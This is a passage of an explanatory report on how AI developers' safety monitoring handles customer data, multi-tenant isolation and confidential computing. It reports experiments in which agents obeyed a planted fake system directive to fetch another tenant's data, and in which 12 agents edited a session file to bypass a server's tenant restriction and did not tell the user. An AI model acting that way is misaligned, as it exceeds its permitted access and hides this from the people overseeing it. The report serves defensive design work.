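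That concession is hard to reconcile with the same announcement's argument that checking each interaction separately "is not sufficient". Anthropic may have judged that large, well-known customers posed little risk for a few months, but even a well-run bank can have its credentials stolen, and the theft of enterprise customers' credentials was one of Anthropic's main reasons for keeping records.

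### The customer keeps the records

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards went into public beta on 23 November 2026. A request passes through it like this:

1. The customer sets up storage in its own account with Amazon or Google, along with an encryption key, access rules and an audit log.
2. One of its agents sends a request, and the model answers.
3. The provider writes an encrypted record of the exchange to the customer's storage and promptly deletes its temporary copy, as Abdullahi describes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.
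4. Monitoring software reads the stored records and looks for patterns across requests.
5. If it finds one, it sends the customer an alert. Anthropic learns of the alert but cannot open the records behind it.

The retention requirement has moved to customers, who must still keep prompts and responses from the Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, Metz reported when the beta opened. Anthropic's documentation also still lists 30 days for these models wherever they are offered. Other press accounts differ. A CX Today headline said Anthropic was dropping the requirement, and The Stack wrote in September that customers would store the data under their own retention policies.

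Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, told Metz that the software would do occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. This seems to mean that each scan lasts 15 minutes, but the description doesn't specify how often scans happen. The interval matters if someone steals a key. If scans were a day apart, the thief could use the key for nearly a day before the first one, and the firm would be alerted only after the theft was over.

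Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports from the product's documentation that the archived records may include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, in a protected format that the customer's own team cannot read directly. So the customer can lock or destroy the archive, but needs more than its own key to read it. Anthropic may have chosen this format because of the reasoning, since developers generally don't want customers to have the raw text. A security team that expects to investigate alerts should keep its own readable log of what its agents send and receive.

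Coverage is narrower than the September announcement suggested. The beta on Anthropic's own platform covers requests sent through the Messages API, the ordinary interface for prompts, from a workspace that the customer has configured for the system. It does not cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions in Claude Managed Agents, which stay under the rules for those features. An organisation that runs its agents mainly on Managed Agents would therefore gain little. Anthropic had also promised support for Microsoft's cloud, but this had not arrived when the beta opened. A firm that does not qualify for the programme remains under the 30-day rule.

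Who runs the scan depends on which of several similarly named products the customer has bought. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the whole data flow stays in its environment. Anthropic handles the data on its own platform, on Claude Platform on AWS (a separate product from Bedrock), and on the Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud, so it presumably runs the scan on those too.

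Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for storage, for reading and writing the data, and for using the key. Turow expects this to be "immaterial" next to what they already spend on cloud storage. The storage, the customer's key and the fully automated review are each optional, according to the September announcement. A client told that a bank has Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should therefore ask which parts the bank has turned on.

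This arrangement leaves the evidence with the party being monitored, a weakness that none of the endorsements in Anthropic's announcement mention. This does little harm if the threat is an outsider with a stolen key, because the firm wants to catch the intruder. But an employee who controls the storage and is misusing the agents could delete the records before the next scan, and so could an agent that has obtained an administrator's credentials. Audit logs and restrictions on deletion help if the culprit does not control those too.

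### The developer stores them under the customer's key

OpenAI has two forms of Private Safety Processing. In the first, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, much as in Anthropic's system. In the second, which OpenAI was still developing in August, OpenAI stores the content on its own servers, encrypted with a key the customer controls. The second form would suit a company that does not want to run its own archive. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the key and so cannot read the content.

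A customer-managed key gives less protection than this suggests, because the monitoring software must decrypt the records to analyse them. OpenAI did not explain in its preview how its software gets access, but Anthropic's guide *Set up CMEK with Google Cloud KMS* shows how such an arrangement can work. The customer creates the key in Google's key service, then gives Anthropic's service account, an identity for software rather than a person, permission to encrypt and decrypt with it. When the software needs a record, it calls the key service. The call appears in the customer's audit log only if the customer has turned on the right kind of logging, which is off by default.

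As long as that permission stands, the developer's software can read everything the key protects. An employee of the developer who could alter the software, or an intruder who took over the software's service account, could read the records without holding the key. The customer might notice an unusual number of calls in its log, but it could not easily tell an improper call from a legitimate scan. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has the same weakness, because its monitoring software also has to open the records. Preventing this requires proof of what software is running, or hardware that seals the data from the machine's owner. OpenAI is testing an approach called private inference that would hide prompts from the company even during processing.

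Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned a broader rollout and a technical white paper for September. The white paper does not seem to have appeared by late November. OpenAI's preview gives no retention period, scanning schedule or list of the interfaces that the system covers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* also noted the lack of detail about false positives. For now, customers comparing the two companies' products have a working beta from one and only a description from the other.

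### How much of "zero retention" is true

Both companies define zero retention by what the developer keeps, so screening ordinary requests and then discarding them comes close to keeping the promise. The exceptions are flagged sessions, legal demands and features that need storage.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards fits the same definition, since according to Help Net Security neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. But there is now a 30-day archive where previously there was none. The law firm may have bought zero retention because it wanted no record of its clients' secrets outside the case files, and an archive in its own cloud account is such a record, which somebody could steal. Anthropic may also be able to keep some data itself. Two days after the beta opened, it still reserved the right in its general documentation to keep flagged inputs and outputs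 for up to two years, whatever arrangement a customer has. The clause mentions zero retention by name but not the new system. Anthropic's statements about the beta imply that it would have no copy to keep, but a careful customer would ask for written confirmation.

When OpenAI stores content under the customer's key, its staff cannot read it. OpenAI is fairly careful with the term "zero data retention" (ZDR). Its preview applies "ZDR deployments" to storage that customers control and describes its own storage separately. Google uses the term more loosely. For some of its own models, Google Cloud keeps logs in the customer's environment for up to 30 days and does not encrypt them with the customer's key. It calls this "ZDR-aligned" for customers whose contracts rule out human review. A customer offered ZDR should ask where the data is stored, who holds the key and whether anyone can read the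 data, because a reassuring answer to one question does not guarantee reassuring answers to the others.

Suspected child sexual abuse images are an exception to the promise at OpenAI and Amazon. US law requires providers to report such material when it is apparent. OpenAI therefore keeps images that its systems flag and has people review them, even for customers with zero retention, as a footnote to its preview states. AWS may store and review flagged images on Bedrock and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a separate filter that Google runs on images sent to Claude.

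Few people would object to this exception to zero retention, and for most companies it will never matter. It could matter to a children's hospital whose agents handle clinical photographs. A false alarm there might show a patient's picture to a reviewer at a technology company, which the hospital bought zero retention to prevent.

### If the customer withdraws its key

A customer can revoke the software's permission to use the customer's key, or destroy the key. Revoking permission makes the stored records unreadable and stops scanning until the customer restores access. Destroying the key permanently locks everyone, including the customer, out of the archive. Neither step affects alerts that have already gone out. Under Anthropic's system of customer-managed keys, neither affects data from before the customer attached its key, because that data stays under Anthropic's key.

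Anthropic's setup guide covers how to add a key but not what happens to new requests after a customer withdraws it. The company's other rules suggest that those requests would fail. Its Mythos-class models reject requests from workspaces without retention, and Amazon blocks requests to Fable when a customer has turned retention off. If the system cannot write or read its records, the customer is in much the same position and would probably lose access to these models until it restores the key.

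There is a good security reason to refuse such requests. If the models kept answering, an intruder with an administrator's account could withdraw the key and then use the firm's agents without any scan. But refusing them also means that someone who removes the wrong permission while clearing out old ones could stop every agent that uses these models, including the one that pays suppliers. Before a firm relies on its agents, it should withdraw a key from a test workspace to see whether the models refuse or keep answering.

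### The four arrangements compared

| | Screen and discard | Developer keeps the records | Customer keeps the records | Developer stores them under the customer's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Zero data retention at Anthropic | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | An option in Private Safety Processing |
| Status in late November 2026 | Available, but not as standard for Mythos-class models | In force since 9 June | Public beta since 23 November | Previewed on 19 August |
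| What is stored | Nothing by default; flagged sessions | Prompts and outputs | Prompts and responses, possibly reasoning | Customer content |
| Where | Nowhere, unless a feature needs storage | Anthropic's servers, or Amazon's or Google's for customers of their services | Customer's own account with Amazon or Google | OpenAI's servers |
| How long | Flagged sessions up to 2 years | 30 days; flagged sessions up to 2 years | 30 days | No period given |
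| Whose key | None needed | Anthropic's on its own servers, or the customer's if eligible | Customer's | Customer's |
| Can find patterns across requests | No, apart from counts and flags | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who runs the scan | Developer, on each request | Anthropic, or Amazon on Bedrock | Amazon or Google on the services they manage; elsewhere presumably Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Provider's staff who may read content | Reviewers of flagged material | Approved reviewers at Anthropic, or Amazon's staff on Bedrock | None, apart from Amazon's checks on suspected abuse images on Bedrock | None, apart from OpenAI's checks on suspected abuse images |

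## Keeping one organisation's data apart from another's inside the service

Suppose the lawyers on the other side of Ms Harlow's dispute subscribe to the same monitoring service as her firm. The service now handles both sides' files and settlement figures. In the earlier case, her file could reach the other side only if an agent picked the wrong J. Marsh. Here, one missing line in a database query could expose it to them without anyone at either firm sending anything.

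Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lowers this risk by letting each customer keep its records in its own cloud account. But the records have to leave storage to be scanned, and the software that takes them out may serve many customers.

### What counts as separate

Barring tenants from reading each other's records is not enough to keep their data separate, because even a warning can reveal which other tenants an attacker has hit. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a stricter rule called noninterference, which requires that the actions of one group of users have no effect on what another group sees. According to SRI, the research institute where they worked, the idea became a formal basis for military systems that hold material at several levels of secrecy.

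They model a system as a machine that changes state whenever a user gives it a command. Let w be the whole sequence of commands so far, each labelled with the user who gave it. Write out(w, A) for what tenant A sees after w, and w∖B for the same sequence with all of B's commands deleted. Then B does not interfere with A if, for every possible w,

out(w, A) = out(w∖B, A)

In other words, A sees exactly what it would have seen if B had never used the service. The content of B's data therefore doesn't affect what A sees. If two histories differ only in what B uploaded, deleting B's commands makes them identical, so A must see the same thing after both.

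The rule covers everything the service shows A, including search results, counts and error messages. It covers timing only if the operator treats an alert's arrival time as part of the output. If B uploads a million traces and A's alerts come an hour late, A could work out that another tenant is busy, though the delay itself is probably the bigger problem for A.

A service that warns some tenants about attacks on others breaks noninterference on purpose. Goguen and Meseguer disliked the usual way of handling such exceptions, which was to label certain programs "trusted processes" and exempt them from the general policy. They wanted a precise policy for each exception. For a monitoring service, this would mean listing in writing which messages may depend on other tenants' data and requiring noninterference for everything else.

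### Testing by changing the other tenant's data

The definition also suggests a test in which the tester keeps A's data fixed, changes B's, and compares what A is shown. In this invented example, A is Ms Harlow's firm and B is the firm on the other side. B's agent has also sent a file to the wrong person, and the file contains the sum that B's client would accept.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
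| B's data | Would accept £400,000 | Would accept £900,000 | None |
| Alert shown to A | Client file sent to outside recipient | Client file sent to outside recipient | Client file sent to outside recipient |
| "Similar incidents this month" on A's screen | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A tester who compared only runs 1 and 2 would pass the service, because the sum never reaches A. Run 3 exposes a leak in the counter, from which A can learn that some other tenant has had an incident. If A knows that only two law firms use the service, it also knows which one. The test therefore has to vary whether B's records exist as well as what they contain. It can prove that a leak exists, but a service that passes may still have one, because the definition covers every possible sequence and a tester tries only a few.

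An operator might hope to skip the second run and have a language model read the outputs for signs of another tenant's data. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, shows why this often cannot work. In the experiments an assistant answers a request for a personal detail, and the answer contains either the user's own detail or another tenant's. If a leaked address looks just like a correct one, a single answer contains nothing to go on. Xu scores monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks they block and the share of clean answers they approve, so guessing scores 50%. The best possible score from one output is

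½ + ½ × D

where D measures how far the outputs of a leaking system differ from those of a clean one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At D = 0 even a perfect reader is guessing.

Nine language models inevitably scored about 50% at D = 0. At D = 1, where a leak might read "your delivery address is O+", a 20-line program scored 100%, while the models averaged only 60.9%. Adding one sentence to the instructions, asking whether the value was the right kind for the field, raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%.

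Xu then returned to leaks that look like correct answers and varied what the models received:

| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One output | 50.5% | 50.4% (the model imagined a second run) |
| Outputs from two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The tenant's true stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Having the model imagine the second run was useless because it usually repeated the value it had already seen. When Xu let models answer that they could not verify a case, they did so only 12.6% of the time, although none of the cases could be verified. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are old by late-2026 standards. Newer models may well detect a blood group in an address field, but they would do no better on a single output at D = 0, because the limit applies to any reader.

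Running the test on a real service is harder because a language model words its answers differently each time, even when nothing has changed. One remedy is to compare only the field in question over several runs. In Xu's set-up, B's value comes from a pool of four, so two runs miss a leak when both draw the same value, which happens a quarter of the time. With four runs, all four must draw the same value for the leak to be missed, which happens about 1.6% of the time. If a leak only makes some answers slightly more likely, the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect half as large needs about four times as many runs.

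Comparing one field also leaves the others unwatched. Monitors told to look only at the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks there but only 1.4% of leaks in a detail mentioned in passing. When told to look for any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks in passing details but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic. This is a good reason to give alerts fixed fields, such as category and severity, and as little free text as possible, so that there is less to compare and less room for a leak.

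Xu also reports a mistake in an earlier version of his benchmark. Two leading models had certified all 40 test topics as sound, but a simple statistical check then found that the other tenant's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A monitor could therefore score well from this pattern alone. Correcting the mistake overturned three of the paper's findings. An operator that wants evidence of isolation should run the comparison rather than accept a model's assessment that the design looks safe.

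### Arrival and the queue

When a trace arrives, the service has to identify which organisation it belongs to. The safe way is to check the sender's credential, such as a signed token, and label the trace with the organisation that credential belongs to. If the service instead relies on a "tenant" field in the trace, anyone who can edit the trace can file it under another organisation's name.

The service must also read the credential carefully. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, describe a hotel-management system that serves many tenants from one database. During development they found that their software accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, and converted them to ordinary ones, so group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same tenant. A credential with a valid signature can also give access to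 the wrong tenant if an administrator has put someone in the wrong group.

The trace then waits in a queue until a worker program picks it up. A label on each item, or a separate queue for each tenant, keeps the tenants' traces separate. The danger is that a worker carries something over from one tenant's trace to the next. Database connections are a common example, because programs often reuse them to avoid the delay of opening new ones. If a connection still carries the previous tenant's identity, the next query returns the previous tenant's rows. The query is correct, and Baig and colleagues point out that nothing in the audit trail would show the error.

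They avoided this by opening a new connection for every request, and they had called the added delay negligible. When they measured it, the delay was 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query, though the private network link they used for the measurements lengthened it. They now think it is worth reconsidering reusing connections and resetting the identity each time. That would be faster, but a single faulty reset would reintroduce the leak.

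### Three ways to store the records

An operator can give each tenant its own database, store all tenants' records in one database and filter the rows by tenant, or use one database but encrypt each tenant's records under a different key.

Separate databases for each tenant are the easiest to reason about, because a query that omits the tenant still returns only the records of the tenant whose database it reached. However, the operator has to run, update and back up every database. Arceo and Narsing (2026) warn in *Securing the Agent* that copying the whole system for each tenant makes the cost rise with the number of tenants, even when many of them hardly use it.

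A shared database is cheaper, but it relies on a filter to keep tenants' data apart. If programmers write the filter by hand, a service with 40 tools and 30 tables has up to 1,200 places where they could forget it, and leaving it out produces no error. Filtering the main table may not be enough. In the hotel system, a query could restrict bookings to one hotel and then look up each guest in an unfiltered shared register. For the worst-affected pair of tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to a record belonging to another tenant, and every such record that Baig and colleagues inspected had a name and telephone number. A monitoring service that kept one register of email contacts for all its tenants would have the same weakness.

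It is safer to apply the filter in one place than to add it to each query separately. Baig and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. In the stronger design, the database applies the filter and the service's account has no permission to read the underlying tables, so a query that tries to bypass the filter gets an error. In the weaker design, a single module of the application adds the filter to every query. Programmers can no longer forget to add it, but any code that connects to the database without using the module can read every tenant's data.

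The hotel system uses the weaker design because changing the production database required formal approval. The researchers tested the stronger design only on a local copy. The stronger design was also faster for users with access to many tenants. With 20 tenants, a query took 1.5 seconds in the stronger design and 10.1 seconds in the weaker one, mainly because the database lacked a suitable index.

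Encrypting each tenant's data with its own key limits the damage if someone copies the disk or a query returns the wrong rows, because the rows are unreadable without the right key. For this to work, the software must be able to use only one tenant's key at a time. A scanner with standing permission to use every key will decrypt the wrong tenant's records too. Encryption also makes searching harder, because an ordinary search index contains extracts of the text and needs the same protection as the records.

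| | Running cost | Damage if a query omits the tenant's filter | Mistake that still exposes data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate database per tenant | Highest; grows with each tenant | None beyond the tenant whose database it reached | Connecting to the wrong database |
| Shared, application adds the filter | Lowest | Every tenant's rows, if the query bypasses the module | Any code with its own connection |
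| Shared, database applies the filter | Low, after work to set it up | None; the database still filters or refuses | Attaching the wrong tenant to a connection |
| Shared, one key per tenant | Low for storage, plus key calls and harder searching | Unreadable rows, if only one key is in use | Software that may use all the keys |

An operator can combine these methods. For example, a bank can use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with both its own storage and its own key.

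### Search

A monitor investigating an alert often has to find earlier records that resemble the current one. A search index ranks records by how well they match, so the best match for "Harlow settlement" may well be in the other side's file.

Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, built a test with three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) and 300 documents. They sent 300 queries in which a user from one tenant looked for another's documents. Without access checks, 98–100% of these queries returned at least one document the user should not have seen. They added attribute-based access control, which compares labels on the user, such as team or tenant, with labels on the document. Leakage fell to zero, and stayed there for 90 queries containing instructions meant to trick the model, because the search never passed the model a forbidden document.

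Neither result is surprising, because each follows directly from whether the search checks permissions. The more useful finding is that the checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search (14 to verify the user's identity and about 5 to find the tenant's store). The language model took from about 450 milliseconds to several seconds, so the added delay is not a good reason to leave the checks out. The test used a simple stand-in for the login system, and a real one might be slower.

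When the filter runs matters more. Some databases apply it during the search, so they rank only the tenant's own records. Others find the best matches across all tenants and then discard other tenants' records. With this second method, the share of relevant passages that reached the top five fell from 100% in a collection of 100 passages to 10% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 50,000, because other tenants' documents had taken those places.

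Arceo and Narsing treat this as a loss of quality, not security, since no forbidden text gets through. But it is interference by Goguen and Meseguer's definition, because the results A sees depend on how many similar documents B has. It is also dangerous in a monitor, which may classify A's alert as a one-off if B's records push A's earlier incidents out of the results.

### The monitor's context and the caches

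The monitor model can serve every tenant safely as long as it starts each job afresh and receives only one tenant's material. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may leak anything in its context, the text it receives for a job, so their design removes other tenants' data before the model starts. Two shortcuts undo this. An operator could put traces from several tenants into one request to save money, or could take the worked examples in the monitor's instructions from real customers' cases. *One Missing Predicate Away from a Breach*, a post on a newsletter for engineers, warns about such examples: the post notes that they can carry one tenant's details into another's prompt even when the database is secure. (A model trained on several tenants' records raises a related problem, since what it learned stays in the model whatever the filters do.)

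Caches are easier to overlook. A response cache stores finished answers and returns one when the same question comes up again. A prefix cache stores the model's internal calculations for the beginning of a text so that another request with the same beginning can reuse them. Both find stored items by a short code computed from the text. If two different texts produce the same code, or if the software for a response cache doesn't include the tenant's identity in the code, one tenant's request can retrieve work done for another. Even a cache that works correctly can leak information, because an unusually quick reply suggests that somebody recently sent the same text.

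Xu cites a published flaw in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, as an example of leakage through shared serving software. He also ran his experiment on outputs from the flawed prefix cache of a production server. Monitors given one output scored 51.0%, while those given two runs and a rule for comparing them scored 92.6%. An operator that only reads its logs would probably miss such a leak.

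The remedy is to include the tenant's identity in the code that identifies each cache entry, so that no two tenants share an entry. This loses some of the savings from caching, but less in a monitor than in other services. The monitor's standing instructions come first in every request, are the same for all tenants and should contain nobody's data, so the operator can let all tenants share the prefix cache for those instructions and separate everything after them.

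### The investigating agent as a confused deputy

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the billing file. A user who had no permission to change that file told the compiler to save some output under its name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing data. Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own broad permissions on behalf of someone who should not benefit from them.

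An investigating agent is in a similar position. The operator gives it tools to search records, open files and run code, because it can't reconstruct an incident without them. If these tools can reach every tenant's records, anyone who can influence the agent may be able to use its access. Many people can influence it, because it reads traces, which contain web pages, emails and documents written by strangers. A file in the other side's trace might contain a note that the case can't be closed without a search for "Harlow". If the agent runs the search and includes the result in its report, the other side receives her data in an alert.

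Baig and colleagues call this kind of agent a stochastic deputy because its choices vary between runs and no number of successful trials guarantees that the next will succeed. It also receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it can't reliably tell them apart. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, find that many systems built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, also mix instructions and data.

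To find out what helps, Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials in which an agent worked for one hotel but had a login that covered three. In one version the agent named the hotel whenever it used the booking tool, and the server checked that the login covered that hotel. This is how most such services work. In 41 of these trials the user asked for the same figures from another hotel, to prepare a comparison. The agent tried to fetch them in 26, and the server supplied them every time. In the other 15, all with GPT-5.6 models, the agent declined.

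The server worked correctly, since the login covered the other hotels. An agent can reach everything its login covers. In the experiment that was three hotels, but in a monitoring service, an investigating agent with an operator's login could reach every tenant.

Adding an instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data reduced leaks to zero in 33 trials, but the true rate could still be up to about 10%, and the result depends on the model. In another test, agents without that instruction were sent a message, disguised as a system directive, telling them to fetch another hotel's data. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro each obeyed in all 18 of their trials, while Claude Opus 5 refused in all 13 and the GPT-5.6 models refused in all 15. An operator that relied on the model to refuse would have to repeat such tests after every update.

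### Taking the choice away from the model

In another version of the experiment, the agent could ask the tool for bookings but could not specify a hotel. The server took the hotel from the session instead. No request for another hotel's data got through the tool, but 12 of 56 agents still obtained such data, 11 of them running on Gemini and one on GPT-5.4-mini. The test stored the permitted hotel's name in an ordinary file, which these agents could edit or replace from a command line. None of the 12 mentioned this in its answer to the user.

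Seven of the 12 changed the file they had been given without moving it. The researchers' first detector missed all seven because it looked for unfamiliar file locations. In a few other trials, an agent used a neighbouring trial's session file, so the log recorded the agent's actions under that trial's name. In a monitoring service, the same error would attribute the effects of one tenant's case to another tenant.

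The tenant's identity therefore has to come from something the agent can't rewrite. In the real hotel system, it comes from a token signed by the login service, and a changed token no longer matches its signature. The deployed server refused every request the researchers sent with an altered, expired or missing token. They did not test a valid token in the same way, so these tests don't show that the whole process works.

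*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a commercial product that takes the same approach. The paper calls enforcement outside the model "the load-bearing requirement" and combines it with short-lived credentials and a record of whom each agent is acting for. By contrast, *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) presents a prototype in which agents from different organisations show each other signed credentials, but the language model decides whether to trust them. The paper's reason is that a model can interpret claims that don't fit a fixed format. A monitor should not leave this decision to a model, because whether a record belongs to Ms Harlow's firm is a simple fact that needs no interpretation.

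The check also has to run on the operator's server. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, an application on the user's machine leaked nothing as long as it called the filtered search, but someone who tampered with the application could call the unfiltered one. Moving the agent's work to the server prevented this and added about three seconds per request, mostly because of the extra steps in using tools.

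These results suggest giving an investigating agent a login that covers one tenant and expires when the case closes. When the monitor flags something in Ms Harlow's firm's traces, the service would issue a login for that firm alone and start a new agent with it. A planted instruction could still mislead the agent, but a search for another firm's records would return nothing. A login for all tenants would remove this protection even in Baig and colleagues' design, which guarantees only that an agent stays within what its login allows.

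The environment where the agent runs code needs the same separation. Anthropic's chat product runs Claude's code in a separate container for each session, with a file system that is deleted afterwards, partly to protect customers from one another. An investigating agent that kept its working files between cases could carry one client's documents into another client's case without running a search.

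### Dashboards and exports

Dashboards often compare a tenant with its peers, and an average over a small group can reveal a peer's figure. Suppose Ms Harlow's firm had two alerts this month, and its dashboard shows an average of six for the two law firms in its area, itself included. The total is 12, so the other firm had ten. Goguen and Meseguer left this kind of inference out of their theory, but an operator has to deal with it. The operator can refuse to show figures for fewer than, say, ten tenants, but someone who can compare the averages from before and after a firm joined could still work out that firm's figure.

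Once the service has emailed a report or sent a file to a tenant's security software, its filters no longer apply, and nothing later in the process corrects a mistake. The destination should come from the tenant's verified settings and never from the trace or the agent, for the same reason that the agent should not choose the tenant. A final check can confirm that every record in the file carries the recipient's label, but it will not detect a sentence in a summary that the monitor drew from another tenant's case. The service therefore has to separate the tenants' data before the model starts writing.

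### How far the evidence applies to monitors

None of these experiments tested a shared monitoring service. Arceo and Narsing used a small set of invented documents, Baig and colleagues studied a single hotel system that their own organisation runs, and Xu's conversations were mostly artificial. The results about databases and credentials should carry over well to one, because a filter works the same way whether the query comes from a hotel clerk's agent or a monitor.

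The rates at which models misbehaved carry over less well to a monitor. A monitor could do worse, because it routinely reads hostile text and its operator may be tempted to give it access to everyone's records. But it can do much of its work by choosing a category and severity from a fixed list, whereas a hotel agent has to answer questions in free text. A fixed list leaves an attacker little room to extract a document, although the monitor's choice could still depend on another tenant's data.

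An operator could measure leakage between tenants without waiting for better research. It could create two fictitious tenants, plant a distinctive false record in one, and check every alert, search result, dashboard and export that the other receives. It could then repeat the test with the record changed and with it deleted. The test would use no real tenant's data, and organisations could reasonably ask for the results before they sign.

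## Analysing records that the operator's staff cannot read

A service that keeps Ms Harlow's file from the other side's lawyers may still be able to read the file itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their employees won't look at customers' records, but both need software that searches those records for misuse. Such software can decrypt a file, find nothing wrong and discard it without anyone reading it. But the people who write the software can also replace it, so the tenant needs to know what would stop one of them from making it copy the file somewhere.

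The operator can rely on policy, giving no employee an account that opens the records and logging and reviewing changes to the software. This works well against curious staff, but anyone who can alter the software can still get around it, as with a customer-managed key. Policy also doesn't protect the records from a court order. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* mentions the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, which compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. OpenAI could produce them because it held them in a form it could read.

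Alternatively, the operator can use a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that, if it works as intended, stops the machine's owner from reading data while a program works on it. The owner can still switch the machine off. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) compares the environment to a digital vault built into the processor and the graphics chip. The tenant can check which software is running inside through attestation, a report signed by the hardware.

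### One record inside a sealed machine

Suppose the law firm's monitor runs on such a machine. The firm's agent has emailed the Harlow file to the wrong J. Marsh, and the firm holds the key to the trace that records this.

1. **Publication.** The operator publishes the monitor's code and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Outsiders build the program from the code and confirm that they get the same hash.
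2. **Measurement.** When the machine starts the monitor, the hardware computes the hash of the software it has loaded.
3. **Signature.** The monitor creates a pair of encryption keys inside the vault. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the public half of the pair and a random number that the firm has just sent. It signs with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. **Check.** The firm's software verifies the signature, confirms that the report includes its random number (otherwise someone could replay an old report) and compares the measurement with the published hash.
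5. **Key release.** If everything matches, the firm encrypts the key to its trace with the public key from the report. Only the program inside the vault can unlock it.
6. **Analysis.** The monitor decrypts the trace and reads it. Anything it writes to the machine's main memory leaves the processor encrypted.
7. **Result.** The monitor sends out a category and a severity, then erases the trace and the key.

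The fourth step is easy to do badly. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a commercial service in which the customer's own software checks the report before sending any data, so the customer does not have to take the company's word. The check confirms which software is running only if the customer has supplied a list of acceptable hashes. Without the list, it shows that the hardware is genuine but little about the program running on it. Phala also ends the encrypted connection inside the sealed machine. If the connection ended at an ordinary server in front of the machine, that server could read all the incoming data.

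The fifth step limits the use of a customer-managed key to one particular program. An altered program has a different measurement, so it gets no key. In Anthropic's arrangement with Google's key service, by contrast, any software using the permitted service account can decrypt. Amazon's key service already supports program-specific conditions for Amazon's own sealed environments, so a tenant would not have to invent the mechanism.

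Red Hat points out that the vault can protect a proprietary model as well as private data. An operator could therefore run its monitor on a machine in the tenant's own cloud account without showing the tenant how the monitor works. This would suit both parties unless the tenant wanted to know what the monitor looks for.

### What companies have deployed

Apple set the pattern in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that need more computing power than an iPhone has. Apple publishes the software of every production release in a log that it can add to but can't edit without detection, and the phone won't send data to a server whose attested software isn't in the log. Apple also left out the remote login that engineers normally use to repair servers. The only logs and measurements that can leave the server are of types specified in advance.

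Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages that Meta can't read. The user's app checks the server's measurement against a ledger kept by a third party, so Meta can't change both the software and the list of approved software on its own.

These are good precedents for hiding a request from the company that answers it, but weaker ones for monitoring. The summary goes back to the user who asked for it, whereas a monitor's result may go to someone the user would rather not inform.

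OpenAI's Private Inference applies the same idea to business customers. OpenAI showed it on 29 September 2026 and began testing it with a small group of customers on 25 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and responses stay encrypted inside what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". The product is in alpha, and OpenAI is still adding the hardware it needs for a wider release. OpenAI's ambitions go beyond business customers, since its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* also mentions ChatGPT and future consumer devices.

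IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report on the trial, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how it implements the system, who is testing it, when it will launch or what it will cost. OpenAI also has not explained where the safety checks run. Activation probes read the model's internal activity, so they would have to run inside the sealed environment with the model. Searching for patterns over several days, by contrast, requires stored records, and OpenAI assigns that task to Private Safety Processing. That product began rolling out in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com.

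If Private Safety Processing runs on ordinary servers, a customer who also uses Private Inference would get only the weaker product's protection. Private Inference would hide the prompt while the model answered, but the safety software would later decrypt the same prompt on a machine whose owner could read it.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that its safety product uses sealed hardware. In its August preview of Private Safety Processing, OpenAI makes promises about what its "personnel" can see but mentions neither sealed hardware nor attestation. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* adds that the systems discard the data after analysis and keep only narrowly defined signals, but gives customers no way to verify this. Anthropic's announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is similar. Until either company publishes more, a tenant should assume that both rely on policy, backed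 by encryption of the stored records.

In the two safety products, the architecture determines where the records are stored, but what happens when the software opens them still depends on a promise. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网科技, 2026) groups the two companies' products together and concludes that privacy has moved from a promise not to look to an architecture that makes looking impossible. That may be true of Private Inference, but not of the two safety products.

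### What an alert gives away

Even a perfect vault has to let the result out, and the result depends on the secret record. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives only an alert's category and severity. It doesn't give the number of either, so suppose there are 16 categories and 4 severities. An alert then has 64 possible values, and the most it can carry is

log₂(16 × 4) = 6 bits

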